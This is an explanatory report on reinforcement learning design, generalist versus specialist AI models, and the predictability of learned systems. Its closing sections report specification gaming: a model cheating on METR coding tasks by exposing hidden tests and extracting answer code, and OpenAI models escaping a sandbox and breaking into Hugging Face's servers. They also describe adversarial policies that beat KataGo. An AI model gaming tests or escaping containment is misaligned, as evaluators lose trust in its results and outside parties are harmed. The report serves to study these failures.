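Teaching is most valuable when the learner would otherwise take a very long time to earn its first reward. That time depends on how rare success is and how long each attempt takes. Suppose random behaviour succeeds once in 100,000 attempts. A robot that needs a minute for each attempt would wait 69 days on average for its first success, while a simulator that runs 10,000 attempts a minute would wait ten minutes. If a person needs an hour to record a demonstration, doing so would save more than two months with the robot but waste 50 minutes with the simulator.

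Success is extremely rare in StarCraft, because a new strategy works only if a whole sequence of decisions goes right. Go games are long too, but AlphaGo Zero didn't need demonstrations to get started. It always played an opponent of about its own strength, so it won about half the time even as a beginner, and it could look ahead from any position and learn from what it found.

For the same reason, teaching has an advantage when the training budget is small, as in the experiment by Ficek and colleagues. This advantage may shrink with more RL.

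The value of teaching also depends on what people know. They understand ladders and safe paths completely, so a learner gains little by rediscovering them. They know much less about the best way to use tools on an unfamiliar web page. In such cases it may make sense to teach a weak learner that would otherwise make no progress, but a strong one may do better if given only the goal. This fits most of the AdaReasoner results, though two models are too few to establish a rule.

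### Fading out the imitation

A designer can teach a system a starting strategy and then stop enforcing it. If training penalises the system for moving away from the policy it imitated, the designer can reduce that penalty as training goes on.

The earlier example of two strategies, with success rates of 60 and 90 per cent and starting odds of 999 to 1 in favour of the worse one, shows what this achieves. With a penalty of strength β, the best balance between reward and resemblance gives odds in favour of the taught strategy of

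999 × exp(−0.3 / β)

- At β = 0.1 the odds are about 50 to 1, so the learner uses the better strategy on only 2 per cent of attempts.
- At β = 0.043 the two strategies are about equally likely.
- At β = 0.02 the learner uses the better strategy more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

A designer could start with a strong penalty for departing from the taught strategy, while the learner still needs that strategy to earn any reward, and weaken the penalty later. The learner would still have to try other strategies sometimes, because removing the penalty doesn't make an unfamiliar strategy easier to find.

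In *The Blindfolded Controller*, Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026) remove the teacher before RL begins. Their teacher is a *decision model*, a pretrained model that reads a description of a situation and chooses from a list of actions. It can act in a new task without further training, but it doesn't learn from the reward. A small network first imitates the decision model's choices, then trains by ordinary RL.

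One test was Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft must fire its engines to land softly. RL alone did not reach an average score of 200 within a million steps. After imitating a single landing by the decision model, the network reached that score in 216,000 steps. It then landed successfully in all 20 test runs, compared with 18 of 20 for the decision model, though with so few runs the difference could be due to chance. Combining imitation with RL beat RL alone on all seven tasks tested and beat the decision model on five.

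Dropping the teacher early is also risky. Khan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that RL can erase what a policy has learned about situations it doesn't meet early in the new training. For example, a learner might learn a skill needed late in a game by imitation, then lose it while practising the beginning. A penalty for drifting from the teacher's behaviour helps to prevent this, and it preserved useful play in AlphaStar. The right time to weaken the penalty therefore depends on how much of the teaching the learner still needs.

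### Teaching an approach instead of a solution

People can also teach in less detail. For a mathematics problem, they might give only the type of problem, the approach and the general steps, instead of showing each calculation. The learner then has to work out the rest.

In *Beyond Trajectory Imitation*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2026) used descriptions of this kind, taken from a stronger model's solutions. For each training problem, the student made eight attempts without the description and four with it. RL rewarded successful unaided attempts. A separate part of training used a correct guided attempt to move the student's unaided word choices towards the ones it made with the description. The aim was for the student to use the approach later without the description.

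The strength of this guidance depended on how much it helped. If *a* is the success rate without the description and *g* is the rate with it, the weight was

0.5 × (*g* − *a* + 0.1) / (*a* + 0.1)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.8. If the student succeeds on 25 per cent of attempts alone and 75 per cent with the description, the formula gives 0.86, which the limit reduces to 0.8. If it later succeeds on 50 per cent alone, the weight falls to about 0.29. If it does better alone than with guidance, 75 per cent against 50, the weight is zero. The guidance therefore fades problem by problem, without a fixed schedule.

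The results are average scores on four mathematics tests. The third row gives the better of two rival methods that mix full solutions into RL.

| Method | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.2 | 20.4 | 42.2 |
| SFT, then RL | 26.9 | 25.2 | 49.9 |
| Full solutions during RL | 28.5 | 26.5 | 49.6 |
| Strategy descriptions during RL | 29.9 | 27.6 | 52.1 |

Strategy descriptions did best with all three models. Full solutions during RL helped the two models with the lower starting scores but not the strongest one. Similarly, the outlines on WebMMU helped only the smaller model. The differences are only a point or two, though. Every method also began with SFT on some full solutions, so this isn't a test of descriptions alone.

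The results depended heavily on how the guidance was applied. When Shi and colleagues removed the limits that kept the guidance from changing the student too abruptly, the 7B model's average score fell to 45.3, below the 49.9 it reached with no guidance during RL. When the guidance kept the limits but used a constant weight, the model scored 50.9.

Shi and colleagues also chose a measure of difference that was meant to leave room for other approaches. Suppose the student uses method A 99 per cent of the time when given the description, but divides its attempts evenly between A and B when unaided. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is about 0.64 with the guided policy as the reference and about 1.61 with the unaided policy as the reference. The second figure is higher because that direction heavily penalises the student for using B, which the guided policy almost never uses. Shi and colleagues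 chose the first direction and say that it doesn't suppress alternatives. This is slightly too strong, since even the smaller penalty reaches zero only when the student copies the guided proportions exactly. RL on the unaided attempts has to preserve B by rewarding it when it works.

AdaReasoner is another case where less specific teaching transferred better. In a further experiment, the researchers taught the 7B model outlines only for jigsaw puzzles, gave it RL on all the tasks, and then tested it with tools that had new names and descriptions. With ordinary outlines, the model scored 28.00 on spatial planning, compared with 30.73 for RL alone. The researchers then replaced the tools' names with random strings and reworded their descriptions in both stages of training, so the model had to read what each tool did. This raised its score to 78.91. The ordinary outlines had apparently taught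 the model to call particular names, while the randomised ones taught it to choose tools by what they did.

### Forbidding some actions

A designer who knows of actions that good solutions never include can forbid them and leave everything else open, which can greatly reduce the search. For example, a task with 20 steps and four possible actions at each step has about 1.1 trillion possible sequences. Ruling out one action at every step leaves about 3.5 billion, or about 315 times fewer.

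Forbidding actions limits what a learner can achieve only if the best solution needs one of them. In Go, a known algorithm can prove that some groups of stones would survive even if the opponent made any number of moves in a row. KataGo's training rules don't require players to capture the hopeless enemy stones inside the areas those groups surround, so KataGo doesn't waste moves on them. This rule is safe because it relies on a proof, though it saves little.

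Proofs aren't available for most practical tasks. A ban on tilting a plate makes sense while a robot is carrying tomatoes, but not when it has to tip them into a bowl. The designer can check a ban by looking for successful attempts that would have broken it, as the coding agent in the robot experiments did when its filter slowed the arm too much. This check misses successes that the ban has already prevented, so it helps to test occasionally without the ban, preferably in simulation.

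Rewards can set similar limits. AdaReasoner's reward is zero if the model breaks the required format at any step, but the format doesn't determine which tools to use or in what order. A wrong answer can still earn partial credit for well-formed tool calls, while a correct one earns full reward whether or not the model used a tool. This encourages the model to practise with the tools without pushing it to use them when it can manage without. Unlike potential-based shaping, this reward isn't guaranteed in general to leave the best policy unchanged. Still, increasing the weight on tool use from zero to twice the weight on accuracy raised the planning score from 71.45 to 93.27 after 100 training steps.

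### Rewarding variety

Instead of teaching a strategy, designers can reward a learner for trying different ones. The best-known test is a maze experiment that Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described in *Abandoning Objectives* (2011). They evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot, keeping and varying the most promising networks in each generation. In one version, the promising networks were those whose robots finished closest to the exit. In the other, called *novelty search*, they were those whose robots finished far from where earlier and current robots had finished. The novelty of a finishing point *x* was

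(1/*k*) × Σ dist(*x*, *μ*_i)

where *μ*_1 to *μ*_k are the *k* nearest finishing points of other robots.

In a hard maze with dead ends near the exit, a search that rewarded robots for getting close to the exit succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. A robot in one of these dead ends already scores well, but to reach the exit it first has to move away. Robots that move away score worse, so the closeness-based search discards them. Novelty search soon stops favoring robots that finish in the dead end, because many others have already finished there.

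Closeness to the exit was a hint that people had added, and in this maze it misled the search. But novelty search also depended on people's choice to measure variety by where the robot finished. Measuring it by the number of turns the robot made might have produced many kinds of spinning. The walls also helped novelty search. When Lehman and Stanley opened the maze so that robots could wander outside it, novelty search rarely found the exit because there were endless new places to go.

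Imitating an expert can be combined with trying new things. In *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025) train a policy to imitate an expert but also reward it for leaving the expert's path. They first train a model on the demonstrations to predict what happens next. The policy then gets a larger reward when that model predicts badly, which tends to happen in situations the expert didn't visit. A second reward encourages it to try actions whose results are still uncertain. The researchers report scores higher than the expert's on Atari games and simulated robots, with fewer demonstrations than earlier work.

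Zhao and colleagues' learner never sees the real score, so it can surpass the expert only if unfamiliar situations tend to be good ones. That is plausible in video games, where a player who survives longer usually sees more of the game, but it would be a bad assumption for a surgical robot. They acknowledge that curiosity-based methods may pursue a goal that the demonstrations didn't imply.

Variety in a language model's answers is also easy to misread. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama, which learned poorly from weak rewards, gave more varied answers to the mathematics problems than Qwen did. They had expected the opposite, but much of Llama's variety consisted of reasoning that didn't support the answer. Across mathematics, science and graph puzzles, the model that learned best had the most variety among its sound answers.

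AlphaStar tied variety to results by using other programs as opponents. Some of these, called *exploiters*, trained only to beat the current main program, and the researchers regularly reset them so that they would find new ways to beat it. Even if an exploiter's strategy was useless against every other opponent, it could expose a weakness that the main program then had to fix. In the simplified setting, adding these exploiters raised the main program's rating from 1540 to 1693, and adding others that looked for weaknesses shared by the whole group of programs raised it to 1824.

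## Do general systems outperform specialised ones?

General language models have overtaken specialised ones at many reading and writing tasks, but dedicated programs still lead in chess and in predicting protein shapes. In medicine, two studies from June 2026 had opposite results.

Developers build specialised systems in several ways, with different results. DeepMind designed AlphaFold from the start for one task, predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Google made MedGemma, a fine-tuned generalist, by training its general model Gemma further on medical material. A developer can also leave a general model unchanged and let it call a specialised tool, such as a chess program or a search engine for medical journals.

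### How breadth can help and hurt

Training on many tasks gives a general system more data for whatever those tasks have in common. For example, a system that has learned grammar from novels doesn't have to learn it again from medical notes. A general system can also attempt a new task as soon as someone describes it, so nobody has to build a new system first. But data from one task can mislead the system about another.

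Suppose a company wants to estimate the average delivery time in its city. Single deliveries typically differ from the average by about 10 minutes, a variance of 100. The company can average *n* local deliveries, or it can add *m* deliveries from a second city where the true average is δ minutes longer. The expected squared error of the combined estimate is

100 / (*n* + *m*) + (*m*δ / (*n* + *m*))²

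The first term shrinks as data accumulates. The second is the error from mixing the cities, and more data from the second city makes it worse. With δ = 2, the results are:

| Local deliveries | Deliveries from the second city | Error, local data only | Error, all data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 4.24 |
| 1,000 | 9,000 | 0.1 | 3.25 |

The extra data helps a company with ten deliveries of its own but hurts one with a thousand. A learner that can tell the cities apart would do better by learning how they differ. But learning many such differences uses up a network's capacity, and tasks can also push the same parameters in opposite directions. Researchers call the resulting harm *negative transfer*.

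Breadth also costs money each time someone uses the system, because a very large model does a lot of computation even for a simple request. Google's paper on MedGemma, *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, reports a 500-fold difference in computational cost between its smallest model and the most expensive one tested.

### What "no free lunch" proves

People who favour specialists often cite a theorem that David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns algorithms that look for a high value of some function *f* by trying one new point at a time, where the numbers of points and possible values are finite. For any two such algorithms, *a*₁ and *a*₂, and any sequence of values *d* that they might see in *m* tries,

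Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₁) = Σ P(*d* | *f*, *m*, *a*₂)

where both sums run over every possible function *f*. Averaged over all of these functions, a clever search does no better than picking points at random.

*No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) gives a version of the no free lunch theorem for learning from examples. If there are *k* possible labels and every way of labelling the examples is equally likely, any algorithm's expected error rate on examples it hasn't seen is (*k* − 1)/*k*. With two labels, that is one half. If a learner sees the labels 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, the next label is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 under this assumption, because the earlier labels provide no evidence about it.

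Almost all of the labellings that the no free lunch theorem averages over resemble the results of coin tosses, with no description much shorter than the full list. Hardly any real problem is like that. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that neural networks are well suited to it. If so, a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on many problems.

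Under the no free lunch theorem, a specialist does no better than a generalist when performance is averaged over every possible function. A specialist's advantage has to come from an assumption about which problems will arise, and a generalist can also benefit from assumptions that hold across its tasks.

### The argument for specialising

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that researchers should stop aiming for general intelligence. They propose building systems that learn new tasks quickly and come to outperform people at them, and measuring progress by how fast a system adapts.

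They use "no free lunch" partly to argue that a system dividing finite energy among infinitely many tasks can give almost none to each. They also point to negative transfer, where learning one task makes a system worse at another, and to large models that send each input to a specialised subset of their parameters, which they take as evidence that breadth has limits. Their main example of a successful specialist is AlphaFold. They expect that a system asked to fold both proteins and laundry would fold proteins less well than a protein specialist, unless it had in effect developed a specialist inside itself.

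Goldfeder and his co-authors accept Sutton's bitter lesson. They argue that computation may make human knowledge of proteins unnecessary, but that a system will still benefit from working only on proteins. This matches the earlier distinction between how broad a system is and how much people taught it.

Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, objected to an earlier version of the argument, and Elon Musk agreed with him. They said the argument conflated general intelligence with universal intelligence, since a human brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have little of each and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

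That reply may be correct, but the tasks people want done are a tiny fraction of possible problems, and they are closely related. Diagnosing an illness draws on reading, arithmetic and biology, so training on one of these can help with the others. The paper accepts that learning several tasks together helps when they share structure. Its preferred method also starts with generic knowledge from unlabelled data, much as developers train a general language model before fine-tuning it. And if a single model can contain specialists, as the paper allows, its user may never need a separate one. Researchers therefore have to measure, field by field, how much a system gains from concentrating on one task.

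### Two studies of medical AI

Specialised tools had a clear lead in 2024. In *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to between 2 and 10 per cent of the questions. OpenEvidence, a language-model system that answers clinicians' questions with references to the medical literature, did so for 24 per cent. ChatRWD, which runs new studies on patient data, did so for 58 per cent.

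Two years later, Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and their co-authors reported the reverse in *Nature Medicine*. They compared two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. Each system answered 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and 500 from HealthBench, OpenAI's test built around health conversations. The systems also answered 100 questions that clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, had asked a version of GPT at work. Twelve physicians scored the answers to the clinicians' questions from 1 to 4 without knowing which system had written them.

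The first two columns of scores come from TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*, and the last from the journal's *Peer Review File*.

| System | MedQA | HealthBench | Real questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2% | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2% | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6 | 3.24 |
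| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3 | 3.17 |
| Google's AI Overview | – | – | 3.27 |

On MedQA, Claude beat OpenEvidence by three questions out of 500. Some of the questions may also have been in the general models' training data, because both MedQA and HealthBench are public. The researchers first used an OpenAI model to grade the HealthBench answers. After a referee objected, they used a panel made up of the three general models they were testing.

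The real questions are better evidence because they were not public and physicians graded the answers. All 12 physicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But the questions came from people who had chosen to ask GPT. The researchers also queried the clinical tools by hand through a browser and the general models through a programming interface, and a referee pointed out that hidden instructions and length limits can differ between the two.

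Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, reports that OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and accused the researchers of hiding a conflict of interest. The company said the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Oermann replied that they had disclosed their relevant interests and stood by the results. UpToDate objected that the sample of real questions was small and that nobody could reproduce it, because the researchers had published only some of the questions.

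Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that physicians preferred OpenEvidence. They used 620 questions that physicians had put to OpenEvidence. Another 149 physicians, matched to the questions by specialty, compared pairs of answers without knowing which systems had produced them. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, the results were:

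- OpenEvidence: +24.7
- Claude Opus 4.8: −1.5
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: −2.1
- GPT-5.5: −21.1

OpenEvidence also led in usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness. But physicians judged its answer more accurate than Claude's in only 38.1 per cent of comparisons, and in the rest they saw no difference or preferred Claude's. GPT-5.5 may have been rated lower because its answers were brief. Its answer was the shorter one in 83.4 per cent of its comparisons, and physicians tended to rate longer answers as more accurate.

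None of the researchers worked for OpenEvidence, but the company ran the survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 1.2 per cent finished the survey. About half of those who finished had OpenEvidence accounts, and the preference for its answers was weaker among the rest.

Each study took its real questions from a product on the winning side. This could explain much of the disagreement if clinicians ask the two kinds of product different things. It can't easily explain all of it, because Feng and colleagues also tested 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14.1 points on accuracy. The use of AI graders doesn't seem to explain the reversal. When Feng's team had the general models judge the same pairs of answers that the physicians judged, the models mostly agreed that OpenEvidence was best. The remaining differences include the versions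 of the systems, how the researchers accessed them, and whether graders scored one answer at a time or compared two.

There may be no single answer to which product is better. It's also unclear what the comparison shows about specialisation, because OpenEvidence and UpToDate don't disclose which models their tools use. Either tool could be a general model with good medical search attached.

Exam scores can no longer settle whether general systems outperform specialised ones. According to OpenEvidence's own figures, reported in TechTarget's *OpenEvidence launches 4 medical AI models*, its newest model answered all 660 MedQA questions correctly and Claude Fable 5 scored 99.7 per cent, a difference of two questions.

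Neither study measured whether patients did better. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Spichak that there isn't enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves patients' outcomes. Exame's *OpenEvidence* (2026) describes an August review of 11 studies of the tool, which found promising results but small samples and inconsistent methods. Jain, Wu and Wang's *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* (2026) also calls the effects on patients uncertain.

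### Fine-tuning a general model

Researchers can test the effect of specialisation more cleanly by comparing fine-tuned and general models of the same size and design. *Large Language Models in the Clinic* (2024) made such a comparison and found that medical models lost less performance than general ones when moved from standard language tasks to clinical ones. MedGemma's developers report that, after medical training, it did only slightly worse than the equivalent Gemma models on general tests and beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images.

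In independent tests, MedGemma performs well for its size, but the largest general models can still beat it. In *From Small to Large* (2026), the version with 27 billion parameters did better than two larger general models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3, but another general model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, got the top score on MedQA. On *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma averaged 78.5 per cent, close to the 80.2 per cent of Google's much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. It was strong at classifying specific disorders but well behind the best general models at drawing up treatment plans.

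*Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most other medical models did no better than general ones. The paper warns against concluding that medical training is useless, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability. A specialised model from 2024 may do worse than a general one from 2026 because it is older. The system that outscored every human contestant at the 2026 programming olympiad had extra training for its task, so fine-tuning can still help recent models.

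Sometimes better prompting works nearly as well as specialised training. In 2023, researchers at Microsoft got GPT-4 to score 90.2 per cent on MedQA with a set of prompting techniques called Medprompt. *From Medprompt to o1* (2024) compares this with 91.1 per cent for Med-Gemini, which had medical fine-tuning and web search.

### BloombergGPT

The quickest well-known reversal was in finance. In March 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg described BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter language model it had trained from scratch on about 363 billion tokens of financial text and 345 billion of general text. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks earlier. By May, researchers from Queen's University in Canada and the bank J.P. Morgan had tested GPT-4 on several of the same financial tasks, and it did better than BloombergGPT on most of them. On questions that required calculations from company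 reports, GPT-4 scored about 76 per cent, compared with Bloomberg's published figure of 43. The two teams prompted their models differently, so the gap is only approximate.

GPT-4 had an advantage in scale as well as breadth, so the comparison doesn't show that the financial text did any harm. It illustrates the risk of building a large specialist from scratch, since a better general model can appear before the specialist has earned back its cost. Bloomberg didn't release its model, so outsiders can't easily repeat the comparison. Later projects such as FinGPT have fine-tuned existing general models on financial data, which is much cheaper and lets developers switch to a better base model when one appears.

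Even in 2023, though, small models trained for a single job remained competitive at some tasks, such as finding the names of people and companies in financial documents.

### Where specialists still lead

The same kind of task has stayed difficult for general models in medicine. Hospitals often need to match a phrase in a patient's notes to one exact entry in a standard list of medical terms, and knowing a lot of medicine doesn't help much with this. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (November 2026) found that general models often made things up and were still less accurate on average than models built for the task.

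A specialist can also do better when a task depends on local rules. *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals* compares models that sort patients' online requests into a hospital's own categories. A model with 0.1 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the hospital's records, beat a general model 70 times its size. The comparison was uneven because the general model had not been trained on those records, but a hospital choosing between the two would face the same imbalance unless it also fine-tuned the larger one.

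In chess, specialised programs have far outperformed general language models. Goldfeder and his co-authors remark that it isn't hard to write a program that plays much better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best human player ever. General language models have played far worse than he does. In August 2025 Kaggle, a Google company that runs data science competitions, held a tournament in which these models played chess without access to chess programs. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 4–0 in the final, and Carlsen, who was commentating, put both at amateur level. Those models are now more than a year old, so their games are weak evidence of how well the newest ones play. But current models would have to play vastly better than those did to match a dedicated program such as Stockfish.

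A language model that can run software doesn't need to play chess well, because it can start a chess engine such as Stockfish and pass on the moves. The combined system is as strong as the engine and can also discuss the game. This is often the most practical arrangement when someone has already built a good specialist program.

Predicting protein structure is similar. No published test seems to show a general language model doing it as accurately as AlphaFold, and scientists who use language models can have them call AlphaFold or a program like it. However, AlphaFold's development partly supports the case for broader systems. The third version, from 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Its developers reported that it was more accurate than many tools built for just one of those combinations. The same physics governs all of them, so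 what the model learned about one could help with the others.

### One robot or many

Robot data is scarce and expensive, which makes sharing it attractive. In 2023 the Open X-Embodiment project, led by Google DeepMind, pooled recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained one model on data from several of them. In laboratories that had little data of their own, the shared model's success rate was about 50 per cent higher on average than with their existing methods. On robots with a lot of data, it did no better than the same network trained on each robot's data alone, but a much larger network did improve on the single-robot version. As in the delivery example, outside data helped most when local data was scarce. The larger network's result suggests that more capacity can reduce the interference.

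The Toyota Research Institute ran a more careful comparison in 2025. It trained a model on about 1,700 hours of robot data covering many tasks, fine-tuned copies on individual tasks, and compared them with policies trained from scratch on each task. The people running the real-world tests didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. The fine-tuned copies were generally more successful and handled changed conditions better, and they could learn a new task with a third to a fifth of the data. The best way to get a robot to do one job may therefore be to start with a model trained on many tasks and fine-tune it for that job.

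## What is lost in predictability and safety?

People sometimes prefer a weaker program because they can tell in advance what it will do. If they wrote its strategy themselves, they can read it and perhaps prove something about it. A learned strategy consists of millions or billions of numbers, and usually the only way to find out what it does is to try it.

### What hand-coded rules offer

Suppose a delivery robot must stop before it reaches an obstacle. If it brakes at a constant rate *a*, it needs *v*²/2*a* metres to stop from speed *v*. A programmer can therefore write the rule

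*v* ≤ √(2*ad*)

where *d* is the distance to the obstacle. A robot that always obeys this rule won't hit anything that stands still. An inspector can check the proof in a few minutes without seeing the robot move. If the robot does hit something, engineers can compare its records with the rule and find out which number was wrong.

The proof depends on the braking rate. If the programmer sets *a* at 5 metres per second squared, a robot travelling at 10 metres per second starts braking 10 metres from the obstacle. On wet leaves it might slow at only 3 metres per second squared, so it would need nearly 17 metres to stop and would hit the obstacle. The proof is still valid, but it assumes a braking rate that the robot can't reach on wet leaves. Similarly, the planned-path controllers described earlier failed on the real drone because it did not behave like their model of it.

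The robot's engineers can fix this fault by changing one number. If a learned policy hit the obstacle, they would probably have to retrain it, and the new policy might fail somewhere else.

Not all hand-coded programs are this easy to check. People wrote most of Deep Blue's 8,000 chess patterns, but nobody could have predicted its next move by reading them. Only short rules with clear assumptions have this advantage, and they are hard to write for most of the tasks in this report.

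### Specification gaming

Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system earns the stated reward in a way its designer did not intend. The best-known early example is a system that OpenAI researchers described in 2016, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing computer game CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim of the game is to finish the race quickly, ahead of the other boats, but it gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The researchers used the points as the reward and assumed that a system with a high score would also finish the race.

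The system found an isolated lagoon where the targets reappeared after it hit them. It steered its boat in circles there, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. According to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), the boat crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players.

In an essay on such cases, DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaped reward that changed the best policy from racing to circling, although the points came with the game and OpenAI hadn't added them. The essay also connects the boat to AlphaGo's Move 37, which surprised experts and proved pivotal in the second game against Lee Sedol. Both systems searched for whatever earned the most reward. In Go the reward was for winning, so the surprise was welcome. DeepMind places the two kinds of solution on a spectrum and says it has no objective way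 to tell them apart.

The search that finds good new strategies also finds loopholes, so a designer hoping for a surprising strategy may get one that exploits a loophole. A hand-coded racing program would have finished the race, though probably with fewer points than the boat in the lagoon.

### How long a task can GPT-5.6 Sol do?

Ten years later, specification gaming can be serious enough to spoil a measurement. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

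METR counted it as cheating when Sol exploited a bug in the test environment or used a method the task disallowed. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. On another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

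The estimate depended mostly on what METR did with those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based partly on other test results that OpenAI shared, it believes Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models.

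The lowest figure is the most sensible one for someone who wants the work done as instructed. It may understate what Sol could do without cheating, because METR's usual method counts a cheating attempt as a failure even though the model might have been able to solve the task properly. But any cheating that METR missed would make the figure too high. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and prompts affects how often models cheat, so the rate isn't a fixed property of the model. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

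In July 2026, this kind of behaviour had consequences outside a test. OpenAI models undergoing a hacking evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

### Beating KataGo

A learned strategy can also fail when the reward is exactly right. KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human player, learned by playing against itself, with winning as the reward. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained other programs to beat it.

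The attackers learned by playing fixed copies of KataGo rather than themselves. During its search, an attacker used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, so it could look for positions that KataGo would misplay, even if any other opponent would play them well. The attackers first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as they began winning.

The first attacker exploited the way a game of Go ends. Play stops when both players pass, and KataGo had trained under computer rules that score the board as it stands. The attacker left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory, which cancelled the points KataGo would have earned there. KataGo passed as if it had already won, and the attacker then passed too and won on points. This attacker won 99.9 per cent of its games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13 per cent as much computation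 as KataGo's.

The researchers then gave KataGo a hand-coded rule that let it pass only when its remaining moves could not affect the result. The rule relied on the proof of a group's survival mentioned earlier. With this rule, KataGo won all 1,000 games against this attacker, and its ordinary strength was barely affected.

The researchers next trained a new attacker against the defended version. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured it, rather than using the passing trick. Against KataGo without search, it won all 1,048 games. With 4,096 simulations a move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best people, the attacker won 95.7 per cent of games against the defended version and 97.3 per cent against the original. Even with 10 million simulations a move, which can take over an hour on a good home computer, the original KataGo lost 72 per cent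 of 50 games.

The passing rule provably worked as intended, but it was written for only one weakness. KataGo had another that nobody had thought of, so nobody had written a rule for it.

The attackers lose to human amateurs at Go. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game, and often detected its mistake only one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the trick from game records and, without a computer's help, won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

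Ordinary testing would probably miss a weakness like this. If a system passes 1,000 randomly chosen tests without failing, its failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below 0.3 per cent, since a higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. But this figure applies only to situations that arise in the same way as the tests. Games against normal opponents don't show how often the system would lose to someone who knows the trick and builds the right kind of ring in every game, because normal opponents almost never build one.

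### Three attempts to defend KataGo

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with rings. The new versions defended well against the original attacker. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attackers against these versions and tested two other defences.

In one of these, they spent nine rounds training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training an attacker against the improved KataGo. In the other, they changed the type of network. KataGo's network detects local patterns, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. So they trained a new Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly. The new program won two of its three games against professionals.

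The table shows how often new attackers won. The attackers within each row are different programs, and the second figure for ring positions comes from a later version of KataGo.

| Defence | Attacker's wins, 512 simulations a move | Attacker's wins, 65,536 simulations a move |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions | 91% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

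The 91 per cent came from the only attack without rings, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones and are just as easy to defend against. KataGo had evidently learned to handle the examples it saw without learning the general idea, much as ELF OpenGo's developers suspected their program had done with ladders.

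The defences did make attacks require more computation. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games at 512 simulations won only 4 per cent at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computation, and they think training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. In their nine rounds, though, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

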